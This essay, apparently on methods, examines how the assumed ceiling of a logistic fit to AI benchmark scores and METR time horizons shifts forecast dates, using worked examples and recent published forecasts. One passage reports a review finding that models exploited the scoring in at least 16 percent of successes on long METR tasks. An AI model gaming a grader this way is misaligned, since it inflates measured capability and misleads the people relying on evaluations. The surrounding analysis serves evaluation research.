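The training run is easier to fit than a frontier series. Its model, recipe and test problems stay the same, so we have good reason to expect one smooth curve. The measurements are frequent and precise. Most importantly, the run is long enough to show the plateau. With B = 1.7, roughly the fitted value, a run that reaches ten times C_mid has already made 98 percent of its gain. A frontier series has none of these advantages until the benchmark is nearly saturated, and each new record usually comes from a different model with a different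 recipe.

The good results also apply only to stable recipes. Some other methods that Khatri and colleagues tried stopped improving early or got worse with more training, and their own starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted before that point could not have predicted the breakdown.

### Ceilings that belong to a recipe

The ceiling A is the limit for one model and training recipe, which can be far below the highest score the test allows. In one comparison, higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. On the same test problems, longer answers and larger training batches also raised it, and a larger model reached a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model.

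A frontier series moves from one such curve to another. If each recipe levels off and a better one then replaces it, the record score can keep rising even though every run plateaus. The latest run's ceiling is therefore only a lower limit on the benchmark's ceiling, and the 0.645 from the long run is not evidence that 35 percent of the problems were flawed.

In the later paper *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They considered the same S-curve but concluded that its ceiling "cannot be identified reliably" without runs long enough to level off, and most of their runs covered only the early part of the curve.

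They therefore fitted a straight line in the logarithm of compute, in which every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. The slope of the S-curve on this axis is

2.3 × B(A − R₀)s(1 − s),

where s is the share of the total gain made so far and 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. Near the midpoint, a recipe with B = 2 and a possible gain of 30 points has the same slope as one with B = 1 and a possible gain of 60. The line describes both equally well without having to decide between them. The price is that it has no ceiling, so it is useful only within or near the range of compute that Shen and colleagues tested.

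In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a model writes new practice problems for itself while trying to prove a fixed set of mathematical theorems. Bailey and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the share of theorems that the model had proved at least once. This share can never fall, so the data are smoother than an ordinary pass rate. They had removed about a third of an initial 5,000 problems, mainly to exclude statements that a language model judged unprovable because of errors in translating them into formal language. Had those problems stayed in, their flaws would also have lowered the ceiling.

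The fits were stable when Bailey and colleagues left out the last 10, 20 or 30 percent of the measurements. The ceiling varied by 1.1 percent when they dropped half the points at random, and they treat differences between methods smaller than this with caution. Their own method's ceiling was 7 percent higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, well outside this margin. However, dropping points from one run doesn't show how much the ceiling would change if they repeated the training, which Khatri and colleagues measured with three runs. Bailey and colleagues note that nobody can observe the true ceiling, and they use the fitted one only to supplement the results of long runs.

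### A ceiling on time horizons

A plateau in time horizons would mean that AI ability had stopped growing, at least on METR's kind of task. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the data support such a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted the curve

h = γσ(δ₁t + δ₂)

to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Here h is the horizon, t is the release date and γ is a free ceiling. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper. As Ge and colleagues describe it, an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, had put the inflection far in the future.

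Ge and colleagues don't state the value of γ, but the curve must be at half its ceiling on the inflection date. OpenAI's o3 came out seven weeks before that date with a horizon of about an hour and a half in METR's original data, and Grok 4 came out a month after it with just under two hours. Half the ceiling therefore lies roughly between those values, which puts the ceiling between 3 and 4 hours. A ceiling of about 3.4 hours, combined with a growth rate of 2.9 per year, comes close to reproducing the fitting error they report.

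The ceiling is low largely because the fit minimized the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve gives 2 minutes for a model whose horizon is 4 minutes, and 144 minutes for one whose horizon is 160. The squared errors are 4 and 256 square minutes, so the second miss affects the fit much more, although it is only 10 percent. With natural logarithms, the squared errors are 0.48 and 0.01, so the first miss has far more effect.

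When the curve is fitted directly to the horizons, the last few models therefore determine its shape. The curve with a ceiling of 3.4 hours gives a horizon of about 20 seconds at the release of GPT-4, whose actual horizon was a few minutes. For GPT-2 it gives less than a thousandth of a second, while the measured horizon was 2 seconds. These misses add almost nothing to an error measured in square minutes, but they would be enormous on a log scale, so a fit on that scale would avoid them.

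The log scale is the better choice for data of this kind, because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with its length and least squares on the raw horizons gives the longest ones the most influence. *How to game the METR plot* quotes a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or from about a third of the estimate to about four times it. Fitting the raw horizons still has some merit, since recent models may be a better guide to the near future than GPT-2 is, and growth has not been perfectly steady since 2019.

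### Horizons measured since

Claude Opus 4.5 had already provided evidence against the fitted ceiling. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gave the model's time horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes in early January, a month before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, which doesn't list the model. However, the lower end of the interval for that estimate is well below 3.4 hours, so this result alone could not refute the fit.

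Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, provides much stronger evidence. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours, more than three times the fitted ceiling. The curve gives about 3 hours for that date.

Measurements this high have their own weaknesses. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and lowered the figure after correcting an error in its analysis. A review also judged that models had exploited the scoring in at least 16 percent of the recorded successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR warns that its results depend more on analysis choices as its set of tasks saturates.

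METR also changed the tasks between the two measurements. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the newer set, o3's horizon is about 2 hours instead of 1.5, so the comparison with the fitted ceiling isn't exact. But these problems would have to reduce the 12-hour measurement by more than two thirds to bring it below the fitted ceiling of 3.4 hours, so that ceiling was almost certainly too low.

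This doesn't prove that growth is exponential. Refitting the S-curve with Opus 4.6 included could give a higher ceiling and a later inflection, much like the drifting ceilings in Van den Bulte and Lilien's marketing study.

### The case for stacked S-curves

Ge and colleagues do not rely on the single curve alone. They also propose that a model's horizon is the product of two parts, the ability of the base model and a boost from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve over time:

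h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t)).

The reasoning term r applies only to models trained to reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Their fit puts the inflection of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, growth in base ability had begun to slow, but reasoning kept overall growth looking exponential. The account also implies that growth will slow again unless there is another breakthrough.

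They prove a theorem for a simpler version, a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Its behaviour follows from the growth rate of log σ(x), which is 1 − σ(x). The growth rate of the whole product is therefore

(1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂) + … + (1 − f_k),

where each f is the level that one component has reached, as a share of its own ceiling. With three components, the growth rate starts near 3 and drops by 1 as each component levels off, until it reaches 0.

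In this simple version, growth on a log scale can only slow down. That fits poorly with METR's data, in which the doubling time has shortened from about seven months in the first study to 129 days since 2023 in the figures Metavert reports. The full model allows growth to speed up for a while when reasoning arrives, because of the added 1 in the formula. A forecaster would then need to know when the next such component will arrive, but the early part of an S-curve gives little information about that.

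The errors don't show which model is best. The two-part model had a mean squared error of 204 square minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential and 27 for the single S-curve. Ge and colleagues point out that these comparisons are unfair. They fitted the two-part model to passes and failures on individual tasks, METR fitted its exponential to log horizons, and only the single S-curve was fitted by minimizing this error. All the errors were also calculated on the data used to fit the curves, and the S-curves have more parameters than the exponential.

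Ge and colleagues aim to show that existing forecasts are fragile. They don't present a firm forecast themselves, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The conference version, *Position*, has the more definite title "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but it repeats that they are not offering a rigorous forecast and calls for better ways to evaluate such forecasts. Their point about fragility still holds even though the 3.4-hour ceiling failed, because different curves fit the past well and disagree about the future.

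Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the fit first among forecasts that a trend would bend sooner than it did, along with repeated predictions that the growth of solar power was about to level off. According to the post, every exponential eventually flattens, but it does not tend to do so at the moment someone analyses it. The post notes that the next model released after the analysis was already far above the predicted curve.

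The post recommends Lindy's law for a trend that nobody understands. Under this rule, a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the trend began in 2019, seven years ago, the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22 percent. The result depends heavily on the starting date. Dating the current trend from o1-preview, about a year and a half ago, gives 2/(1.5 + 2), or 57 percent. The rule is a useful guard against assuming that a change is imminent, but it doesn't determine which starting date is right.

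The post's other demand, that anyone who predicts a plateau explain what will cause it, is more useful. Possible causes include limits on data centres or algorithmic progress. Ge and colleagues propose a mechanism, the exhaustion of gains from reasoning, but they measure it only through the same horizons. An independent estimate of those limits would provide information about the ceiling that the curve lacks.

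Forecasts of continued growth also turned out too low. A METR employee reports in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that software forecasts made on 14 January 2026 already seemed much too conservative by February.

### Four trends through the same results

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tests different trends by fitting a two-parameter item response theory (IRT) model to the individual task results. In this model, a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time a person needs, plus a random amount, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. AI models' abilities follow one of four trends over time: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law or an S-curve with a ceiling. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

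All four fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results differ by at most about 6 points on a log-likelihood scale. Their forecasts differ much more. The table gives the dates at which the 50 percent horizon would reach one month and 125 years of human work, with 95 percent intervals.

| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
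| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

Each interval accounts for uncertainty within one trend but not for the choice of trend. A forecaster who picked the straight line would give a 14-month interval for when the horizon reaches one month, ignoring both the faster trends and the possibility that it never reaches that length.

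The S-curve's near-certain result is suspicious. A straight line is the limit of an S-curve as its ceiling and midpoint move ever further away, so if the data can't distinguish the two trends, they can't rule out a very high ceiling. The starting assumptions about the ceiling probably strongly influenced this result. The analysis did not test how the results would change with different assumptions, and it included the S-curve with little justification beyond "why not". The "never" in the table should therefore carry little weight as a forecast.

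A METR researcher replied that the curved trends might fit less well if the analysis went back to GPT-2, and expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best. When the author added the older models, the scores became even closer, differing by at most about 3 points, but the trend now had a visible kink just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve fit well. The extra years of data did little to determine the ceiling, because the older results may belong to a different trend.

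The choice of success rate can change the dates as much as the choice of trend. For a task of average difficulty for its length, the straight-line trend reaches an 80 percent horizon of one month in February 2029. For a randomly chosen task of that length, the date is October 2030, because some tasks are much harder than their length suggests. METR staff questioned the size of this gap. One, a statistician, had built a similar model and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas the reanalysis got far shorter ones. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in estimated task times as real differences in difficulty. By his count, people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks, and the times for the rest were estimates.

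This analysis also puts the S-curve's ceiling on ability, which rises with the logarithm of hours, whereas Ge and colleagues put theirs on hours. The choice of scale greatly changes the estimated ceiling. GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds and Opus 4.6's of 12 hours are about 14 doublings apart. If an S-curve in hours had its inflection at 12 hours, its ceiling would be 24 hours, one doubling away. If an S-curve in log hours started at GPT-2's level and had its inflection at 12 hours, its ceiling would be another 14 doublings away, at about 260,000 hours, or 30 years of nonstop work.

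## How a wrong ceiling moves a forecast date

A forecaster who can't estimate a benchmark's ceiling from its scores still has to assume one to fit the curve. A wrong ceiling will usually make the forecast date too early or too late. The direction of the error depends on how high the threshold is and whether it is a raw score or a share of the benchmark's sound items.

### The crossing date for a curve with a ceiling

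At the crossing date t*, the four-parameter curve equals the threshold y*:

y* = c + (d − c)σ(k(t* − t0)).

Subtracting c and dividing by d − c gives

(y* − c)/(d − c) = σ(k(t* − t0)).

The left side is the share of the distance from floor to ceiling that lies below the threshold. The remaining share is (d − y*)/(d − c), so the odds are (y* − c)/(d − y*). The logarithm of the odds undoes the logistic function and leaves k(t* − t0). Dividing by k and adding t0 gives the date:

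t* = t0 + (1/k) · ln((y* − c)/(d − y*)).

With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, this simplifies to t0 + logit(y*)/k. The ceiling enters only through d − y*, the gap between the ceiling and the threshold. As the gap shrinks towards zero, the logarithm grows without limit, and so does the forecast date. If the threshold is at or above the ceiling, the equation has no solution, because the curve never reaches the threshold.

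In an invented benchmark, one item in ten is flawed and no model can pass the flawed items, so the true ceiling is 90 percent. The floor is zero, k is 1.5 per year, and the midpoint falls at year 0. The best model scores 16.4 percent at year −1 and 73.6 percent at year 1. For simplicity, these scores contain no noise. The formula gives the best model a raw score of 85 percent at year 1.89, 89 percent at year 2.99 and 89.9 percent at year 4.53. Each tenfold reduction in the gap to the ceiling takes about another year and a half, and the model never reaches 90 percent.

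### Refitting the slope and the midpoint

The obvious way to find the effect of a wrong ceiling is to differentiate the formula with respect to d while holding k and t0 fixed:

∂t*/∂d = −1/(k(d − y*)).

For a threshold of 85 percent in the example, this is −1/(1.5 × 0.05), or −13.3. Raising the ceiling by one percentage point would then make the crossing date about seven weeks earlier.

This answer is misleading because a forecaster chooses d first and then fits k and t0 to the two observed scores. Someone who assumes a ceiling of 100 percent will get a k of 1.33 and a midpoint, t0, at year 0.23, instead of the true values of 1.5 and 0. These changes partly cancel the effect of the higher ceiling, so an extra point of ceiling brings the date forward by about four weeks instead of seven.

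The table compares the two calculations for a forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100 percent.

| Raw threshold | True date (year) | 100% ceiling, k and t0 held fixed | 100% ceiling, k and t0 refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 73.6% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 85% | 1.89 | 1.16 | 1.54 |
| 89% | 2.99 | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| 90% | never | 1.46 | 1.88 |

For a threshold of 85 percent, holding k and t0 fixed gives an error of almost nine months, but the forecaster's actual error is about four months. For 50 percent, holding them fixed also gets the direction of the error wrong, since it puts the crossing too early while the refitted curve puts it slightly too late.

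The refitted curve passes through both observed scores. It runs slightly below the true curve between them and above it after the second. A wrong ceiling therefore has little effect on the estimated date for a threshold that the scores have already passed. For thresholds above the latest score, the error in the date grows with the distance from that score, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches the true ceiling. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100 percent can give a date for a score above the true ceiling, which will never be reached.

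A third score would not have revealed the mistake. At year 0 the true curve is at 45.0 percent and the refitted one at 42.5, a gap smaller than the 3.5-point standard error of a score in that region on a 200-question benchmark. By year 2 the curves are 5.6 points apart, more than twice the standard error at that score level, but the best model has by then passed 85 percent, so it is too late to correct that forecast.

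The same calculation works when the horizontal axis shows compute. If each unit were a tenfold increase in training compute instead of a year, an error of 0.35 units would be a factor of 2.25. The forecaster would estimate that a raw score of 85 percent requires less than half the compute it actually does.

### Raw scores and shares of the sound items

A threshold of "90 percent" can mean a raw score of 90 percent, as a leaderboard would show it, or mastery of 90 percent of the items that can be passed. In the example, a model that has mastered 90 percent of the passable items has a raw score of 0.9 × 90, or 81 percent, and the best model reaches that score at year 1.46.

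A forecaster who assumes that every item is sound will treat mastery of 90 percent of the sound items as a raw score of 90 percent. The refitted curve reaches that score at year 1.88, which makes the forecast five months too late. With the same curve, the forecast for a raw threshold of 85 percent was four months too early.

This happens because the wrong ceiling raises the target more than it raises the curve. At year 1.46, the refitted curve is at 83.8 percent, 2.8 points above the true score of 81. But the forecaster is waiting for 90 percent, which is 9 points above the raw score that corresponds to mastery. A raw threshold doesn't change with the ceiling, so only the error in the curve affects the forecast date.

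The next table gives both dates for five assumed ceilings, with k and t0 refitted each time.

| Assumed ceiling | Refitted k | Refitted midpoint | Raw score of 85% | 90% of the sound items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.90 | −0.29 | never | 0.87 |
| 85% | 1.65 | −0.13 | never | 1.20 |
| 90% (true) | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.89 | 1.46 |
| 95% | 1.40 | 0.12 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 100% | 1.33 | 0.23 | 1.54 | 1.88 |

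As the assumed ceiling rises, the forecast date gets earlier for the raw score and later for the sound items.

A ceiling that is too low causes larger errors. With an assumed ceiling of 80 percent, mastery of 90 percent of the sound items corresponds to a raw score of 72 percent. The best model already scores 73.6 percent at year 1, so the forecaster concludes that models passed the threshold at year 0.87. The best model has actually mastered only 82 percent of the sound items at year 1 and needs almost another half-year to reach 90 percent. The same forecaster predicts that no model will ever reach a raw score of 85 percent, but one does so at year 1.89.

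For a threshold expressed as a share s of the sound items, y* is sd when the floor is zero, and the formula simplifies to

t* = t0 + (1/k) · ln(s/(1 − s)).

The ceiling no longer appears in the expression for this date, so it affects the date only through the refitted slope k and midpoint t0. The choice of ceiling moves the date by a full year between the top and bottom rows of the table, but anyone who held k and t0 fixed would conclude that it makes no difference.

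All these errors, measured in years, are larger when progress is slower. If the same two scores had been four years apart instead of two, every error would be twice as large.

### Thresholds that trigger precautions

Suppose the invented benchmark tests a dangerous skill, and a developer needs six months to put safeguards in place before its models master 90 percent of the sound tasks. If the developer assumes a ceiling of 100 percent, it expects them to reach that level at year 1.88 and starts work at year 1.38. The models actually reach it at year 1.46, so they run without the safeguards for about five months. If the developer assumes a ceiling of 80 percent, it finishes the safeguards earlier than necessary, which costs money and perhaps delays a product but exposes nobody to the danger. For a threshold that represents a real ability, a late forecast is usually worse than an early one,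 so the cautious choice is the lowest ceiling that the evidence allows.

When a rule or contract takes effect at a raw score above the latest one, the highest plausible ceiling instead gives the safest date. If the threshold is 85 percent, a developer that assumes a ceiling of 80 percent will not prepare, because it expects scores never to get that high. A developer that assumes a ceiling of 100 percent will be ready about four months early.

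No single ceiling is therefore cautious for every purpose, so a forecaster who calls an estimate "conservative" has to say which kind of threshold it is for. Warnings that come too early cause unnecessary work, and a developer that has prepared twice for a danger that didn't arrive may not take the third forecast seriously.

A policy can avoid most of the problem by using a threshold in the middle of the range. One developer did this when it promised a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations at 50 percent on LiveCodeBench. In the invented example, the forecast date for a raw score of 50 percent is year −0.02 with an assumed ceiling of 80 percent and year 0.23 with one of 100 percent, only three months later. But a raw trigger at or above the true ceiling would never take effect, however dangerous the models became. An accurate forecast would not fix this, so the developer would have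 to lower the trigger or restate it as a share of the sound items.

### A probability of "never"

A forecaster who is unsure of the ceiling can use a probability distribution over d instead of a single value. Suppose each of the five ceilings in the table has a 20 percent chance of being correct. For mastery of 90 percent of the sound items, every ceiling gives a date, and the average is year 1.42. For a raw score of 85 percent, two ceilings give no date. The forecast is then a 60 percent chance that models reach the score by year 1.89 and a 40 percent chance that they never do.

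That forecast has no useful mean. If "never" counts as an infinite wait, any probability of "never" above zero makes the mean infinite. Leaving out the "never" cases gives a mean of year 1.69, but this number can mislead badly. Suppose new evidence convinces the forecaster to rule out a ceiling of 90 percent and move its 20 percent probability to a ceiling of 80 percent. The forecast becomes more pessimistic, with the chance of ever reaching the threshold falling from 60 to 40 percent, but the mean of the remaining dates gets earlier, from year 1.69 to year 1.59.

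When a forecaster refits a curve with a free ceiling to thousands of resamples of the data, some of the fitted curves will level off below the threshold and have no crossing date. If the program accidentally leaves those curves out when it calculates an interval for the date, the interval will be earlier and narrower than it should be, because it describes only the resamples with high enough ceilings.

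The median is safer, because it doesn't depend on how late the late dates are. In the example it is year 1.89. But once the probability of "never" passes 50 percent, the median is also "never". The most informative summary gives the probability of a crossing by each of several dates and the probability of no crossing at all. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice may give their estimates as probability distributions, so they could report a forecast in this form.

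A ceiling just above the threshold produces a very late forecast date, but the date grows only logarithmically as the gap between them shrinks. If a smooth distribution of ceilings lies entirely above the threshold, the mean forecast date is therefore finite. A forecast can also be "never" for reasons other than the ceiling. For example, some fits to METR's time horizons assume that ability itself levels off.

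*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI systems will be able to do all the programming work of a leading AI company, and it includes a distribution over the ceiling. One of its methods starts from the date when models saturate RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems from METR. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts. Models can score above 1 by beating the experts, and the scoring sets no upper limit.

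Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve with a floor of 0 to the record scores and drew the ceiling from a normal distribution centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The benchmark's designers had estimated a range for the highest possible score on each task, and the midpoints of those ranges average 1.67. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, below that average, to make sure the threshold was achievable. Their fit gave a saturation date in 2026.

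A ceiling of 1.5 is two standard deviations below the distribution's mean of 2.0, so the probability that models never reach the threshold is about 2.3 percent. This has almost no effect on the median. However, the mean of 2.0 is well above the quoted value of 1.67. With a mean of 1.67 and the same standard deviation, the probability would be about 25 percent.

They found that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moves the saturation date by about half a year, and concluded that the ceiling doesn't matter much within this range. But the effect can't be the same size in both directions. If the curve's early growth stays the same, lowering the ceiling from 2.0 to 1.75 delays the threshold crossing about twice as much as raising it to 2.25 advances it, because the lower ceiling is much closer to the threshold.

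The 80 percent interval on Lifland and Jurkovic's fitted curve comes only from uncertainty about the ceiling, and they warn that it doesn't represent their real uncertainty. Their own 80 percent intervals for saturation were wider, running from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores on several benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that the highest possible average score across the seven RE-Bench tasks was 1.82, but some participants predicted more than that. Based on their written reasons, Epoch AI suspects that they had not considered the limit. The median prediction was 1.1, and the best actual score was 1.13, on five of the seven tasks.

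### The ceilings in published forecasts

Most published forecasts of pass rates put the ceiling at 100 percent, often without comment. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, describe how earlier work by Finnveden and by Owen related benchmark results to compute. If E is a model's error rate on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is its training compute, the relationship is

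logit(E) ≈ β log C + α.

This equation has no parameter for a floor or a ceiling. As compute grows, the error falls towards zero and the score rises towards 100 percent of the scale.

Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with a small set of ability scores, S, which they calculated from each model's results on standard benchmarks. They also added a parameter, h:

E ≈ hσ(β · S + α).

They allowed h, the ceiling on the error rate, to vary between 0.8 and 1. The error rate approaches h when ability is very low, so the score has a floor of 1 − h. The score still has a ceiling of 100 percent, because the error rate approaches zero when ability is very high, whatever the value of h. In most of their fits, h was exactly 1. On two benchmarks for AI agents it was 0.99 and 0.97, giving floors of 1 and 3 percent.

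The fixed ceiling probably did little damage to their own forecasts. They published their fitted equations in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, with reasonable results. Several of their tasks, such as subtracting three-digit numbers, should have few errors in their answer keys. They also judged the forecasts by the error in predicted scores, not dates. Near a plateau, a forecast that is off by a few points in the score can be off by a year or more in the date.

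Kearns criticises this family of models for ignoring measurement error, including mistakes by the people who label the correct answers. Adding random noise to the model would address only part of this criticism, because wrong labels lower the scores of all strong AI systems in the same way. The model also needs a lower ceiling.

Pimpale and colleagues followed Ruan and colleagues in assuming an S-shaped link between ability and benchmark scores, but left out h. Their curve is σ(ax + b), with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. They changed the ceiling only for RE-Bench, where the scoring obviously required it, setting it at 1.67. They kept it at 1 for SWE-bench Verified, where the limit depends on flaws that nobody had fully counted.

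The ceiling is free in the S-curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted to scores as a function of log compute. Their curve is

y₀ + Lσ(a + βz),

where z is the logarithm of training compute. The ceiling is y₀ + L, which can take any value up to 1. They wanted to find the score that only about 2 percent of models with a given amount of compute would beat. Their fitting method therefore penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. This pulls the curve up to the best models without letting a single lucky or contaminated result determine it.

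Each fit was tested on models from the following period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended share. But these tests covered only the range of compute that both periods shared. The results show that the curve fits well within that range, but not whether the fitted ceiling would hold for models trained with much more compute.

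Their mathematics results show why it might not. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, newer models kept beating the curve fitted to older ones. In a second analysis, which included both the size and the release date of each model, the score attainable with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. A plateau in compute at any one time is therefore a limit of the training methods of that time. To get a crossing date from such a curve, a forecaster would need to predict how fast compute will grow and also how fast the curve itself will rise. (The second analysis has no free ceiling. It predicts the logit of the score, so its ceiling is 100 percent again.)

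### Two dated forecasts and their outcomes

Pimpale and colleagues forecast specific dates for reaching 90 percent on two benchmarks. The table compares their dates for the best-tuned agents with a date by which a model had passed 90 percent.

| Benchmark | Central forecast | 95% interval | Passed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 7 April 2026 |
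| Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 5 February 2026 |

The SWE-bench Verified forecast was almost exactly right. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations, so the date would be later if we counted only models on general release.

The path to 90 percent was much less regular than the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had predicted 87 percent for the beginning of 2026, but according to Epoch AI the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9 percent. A rise from 87 percent in January to 90 percent in mid-March implies a k of about 1.5 per year. At that rate, and with a ceiling of 100 percent, the rise from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8 percent to 93.9 percent should have taken about ten months, but it took two.

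Participants in the AI Digest survey made a similar mistake when predicting the score for the end of 2025. Their median prediction was 88 percent. Some reasoned that scores rise quickly in the steep part of an S-curve, so they predicted a value near the benchmark's saturation point, which they put at around 90 percent. The real score was lower. Epoch AI doubted that flawed tasks explained the shortfall, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent and the many models it had tested had together solved 87 percent of the tasks. The later score of 93.9 percent supported Epoch AI's doubt.

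The assumed ceiling could have changed this forecast a lot. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent that matches the predictions for January and March 2026 passes through about 25 percent at the start of 2024 and 60 percent at the start of 2025. Refitting the curve through those two points with a ceiling of 95 percent moves the date it reaches 90 percent from March to July 2026. With a ceiling of 90 percent, the curve never reaches 90 percent. If 5 to 10 percent of the tasks had been flawed and models had been unable to pass any of them, the curve could have reached 90 percent at any time from July 2026 onward, or never.

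The success of the forecast is therefore weak evidence for a ceiling of 100 percent, because a somewhat lower ceiling and somewhat faster progress would have given the same date. The outcome also doesn't show which meaning of "90 percent" was better. With a ceiling of 95 percent, mastering 90 percent of the sound tasks would give a raw score of 85.5 percent, and the jump from 80.8 to 93.9 percent passed both that score and a raw score of 90 percent.

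Uncertainty about the ceiling also affects other quantities calculated from a score. A commenter on the forum post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons, based on how long each task had taken a person. By this method, the 50 percent horizon rose from 6 hours for Opus 4.6 to 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. The commenter had never published the method because the benchmark seemed to saturate well below 100 percent, and without a known saturation point the horizons "could really be anything". The worry is justified, because the log odds rise by 1.3 between the two models if the ceiling is 100 percent but by 2.7 if it is 95 percent, so the same two scores would represent about twice as much progress under the lower ceiling.

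Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for Cybench was far too cautious. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, solved every challenge in all 30 of its trials in Anthropic's tests. Its release came ten months before the forecast's central date and about two months before the 95 percent interval began. The survey participants' median prediction for the end of 2025 was also too low, at 62 percent, when the best score was 82 percent.

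Anthropic used only 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges because the others did not suit its computer setup. If Opus 4.6 had failed all five of the missing challenges, its score on the full benchmark would have been 87.5 percent, just below the 90 percent threshold. Solving one of them would have been enough to reach it, so the crossing date is probably right, but it is based on a reduced version of the benchmark.

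A perfect score on those 35 challenges means that the 100 percent ceiling was correct for them. The Cybench forecast was still off by ten months, while the SWE-bench Verified forecast, for which that ceiling was more doubtful, was off by about a month. The Cybench error must have come mainly from misjudging the speed of progress. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

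## Measuring the achievable maximum and rescaling scores

A forecaster can try to measure the ceiling instead of fitting it or assuming that it is 100 percent. To do this, the forecaster checks the benchmark's questions and grader, works out the achievable maximum (the highest score a perfect solver could expect), and divides the models' scores by it. This is possible years before any model comes near the ceiling, when the scores themselves contain almost no information about it.

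### The rescaled score

With a floor c and an achievable maximum d, a raw score y becomes

(y − c)/(d − c).

Rescaling converts a score equal to guessing to 0 and a score equal to the maximum to 1. On a four-option test with a maximum of 95 percent, a raw score of 75 percent becomes (75 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 0.71. The forecaster can then fit an ordinary logistic curve from 0 to 1.

Rescaling doesn't change the model. A least-squares fit to the rescaled scores gives the same k and t0 as a four-parameter fit to the raw scores with c and d held fixed, because the division scales every residual by the same factor. The only difference is where d comes from, so a wrong d moves the crossing date just as it would in a fitted curve.

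Epoch AI rescales scores this way for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. It sets the score for random guessing to 0 and, if it knows a benchmark's error rate, sets the maximum achievable score to 1. If it doesn't know the error rate, it leaves the maximum at 100 percent, and so treats unaudited benchmarks as free of errors.

### FrontierMath before and after its repair

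FrontierMath is the clearest example, because Epoch AI measured the benchmark's error rate and then corrected the errors. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. In the original version, 43 percent of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40 percent of those in Tier 4 had errors. If no model can pass a flawed problem, the maximum achievable score is 57 percent for Tiers 1 to 3 and 60 percent for Tier 4. Dividing by these maximums rescales a raw score of 40 percent to 70 percent in Tiers 1 to 3 and 67 percent in Tier 4.

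No raw score in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) exceeded either maximum. The highest were GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 39.6 percent on Tier 4, which rescale to 92 and 66 percent. On Tiers 1 to 3, the model had therefore solved nearly all the sound problems, though its raw score made it seem to fail almost half the full set.

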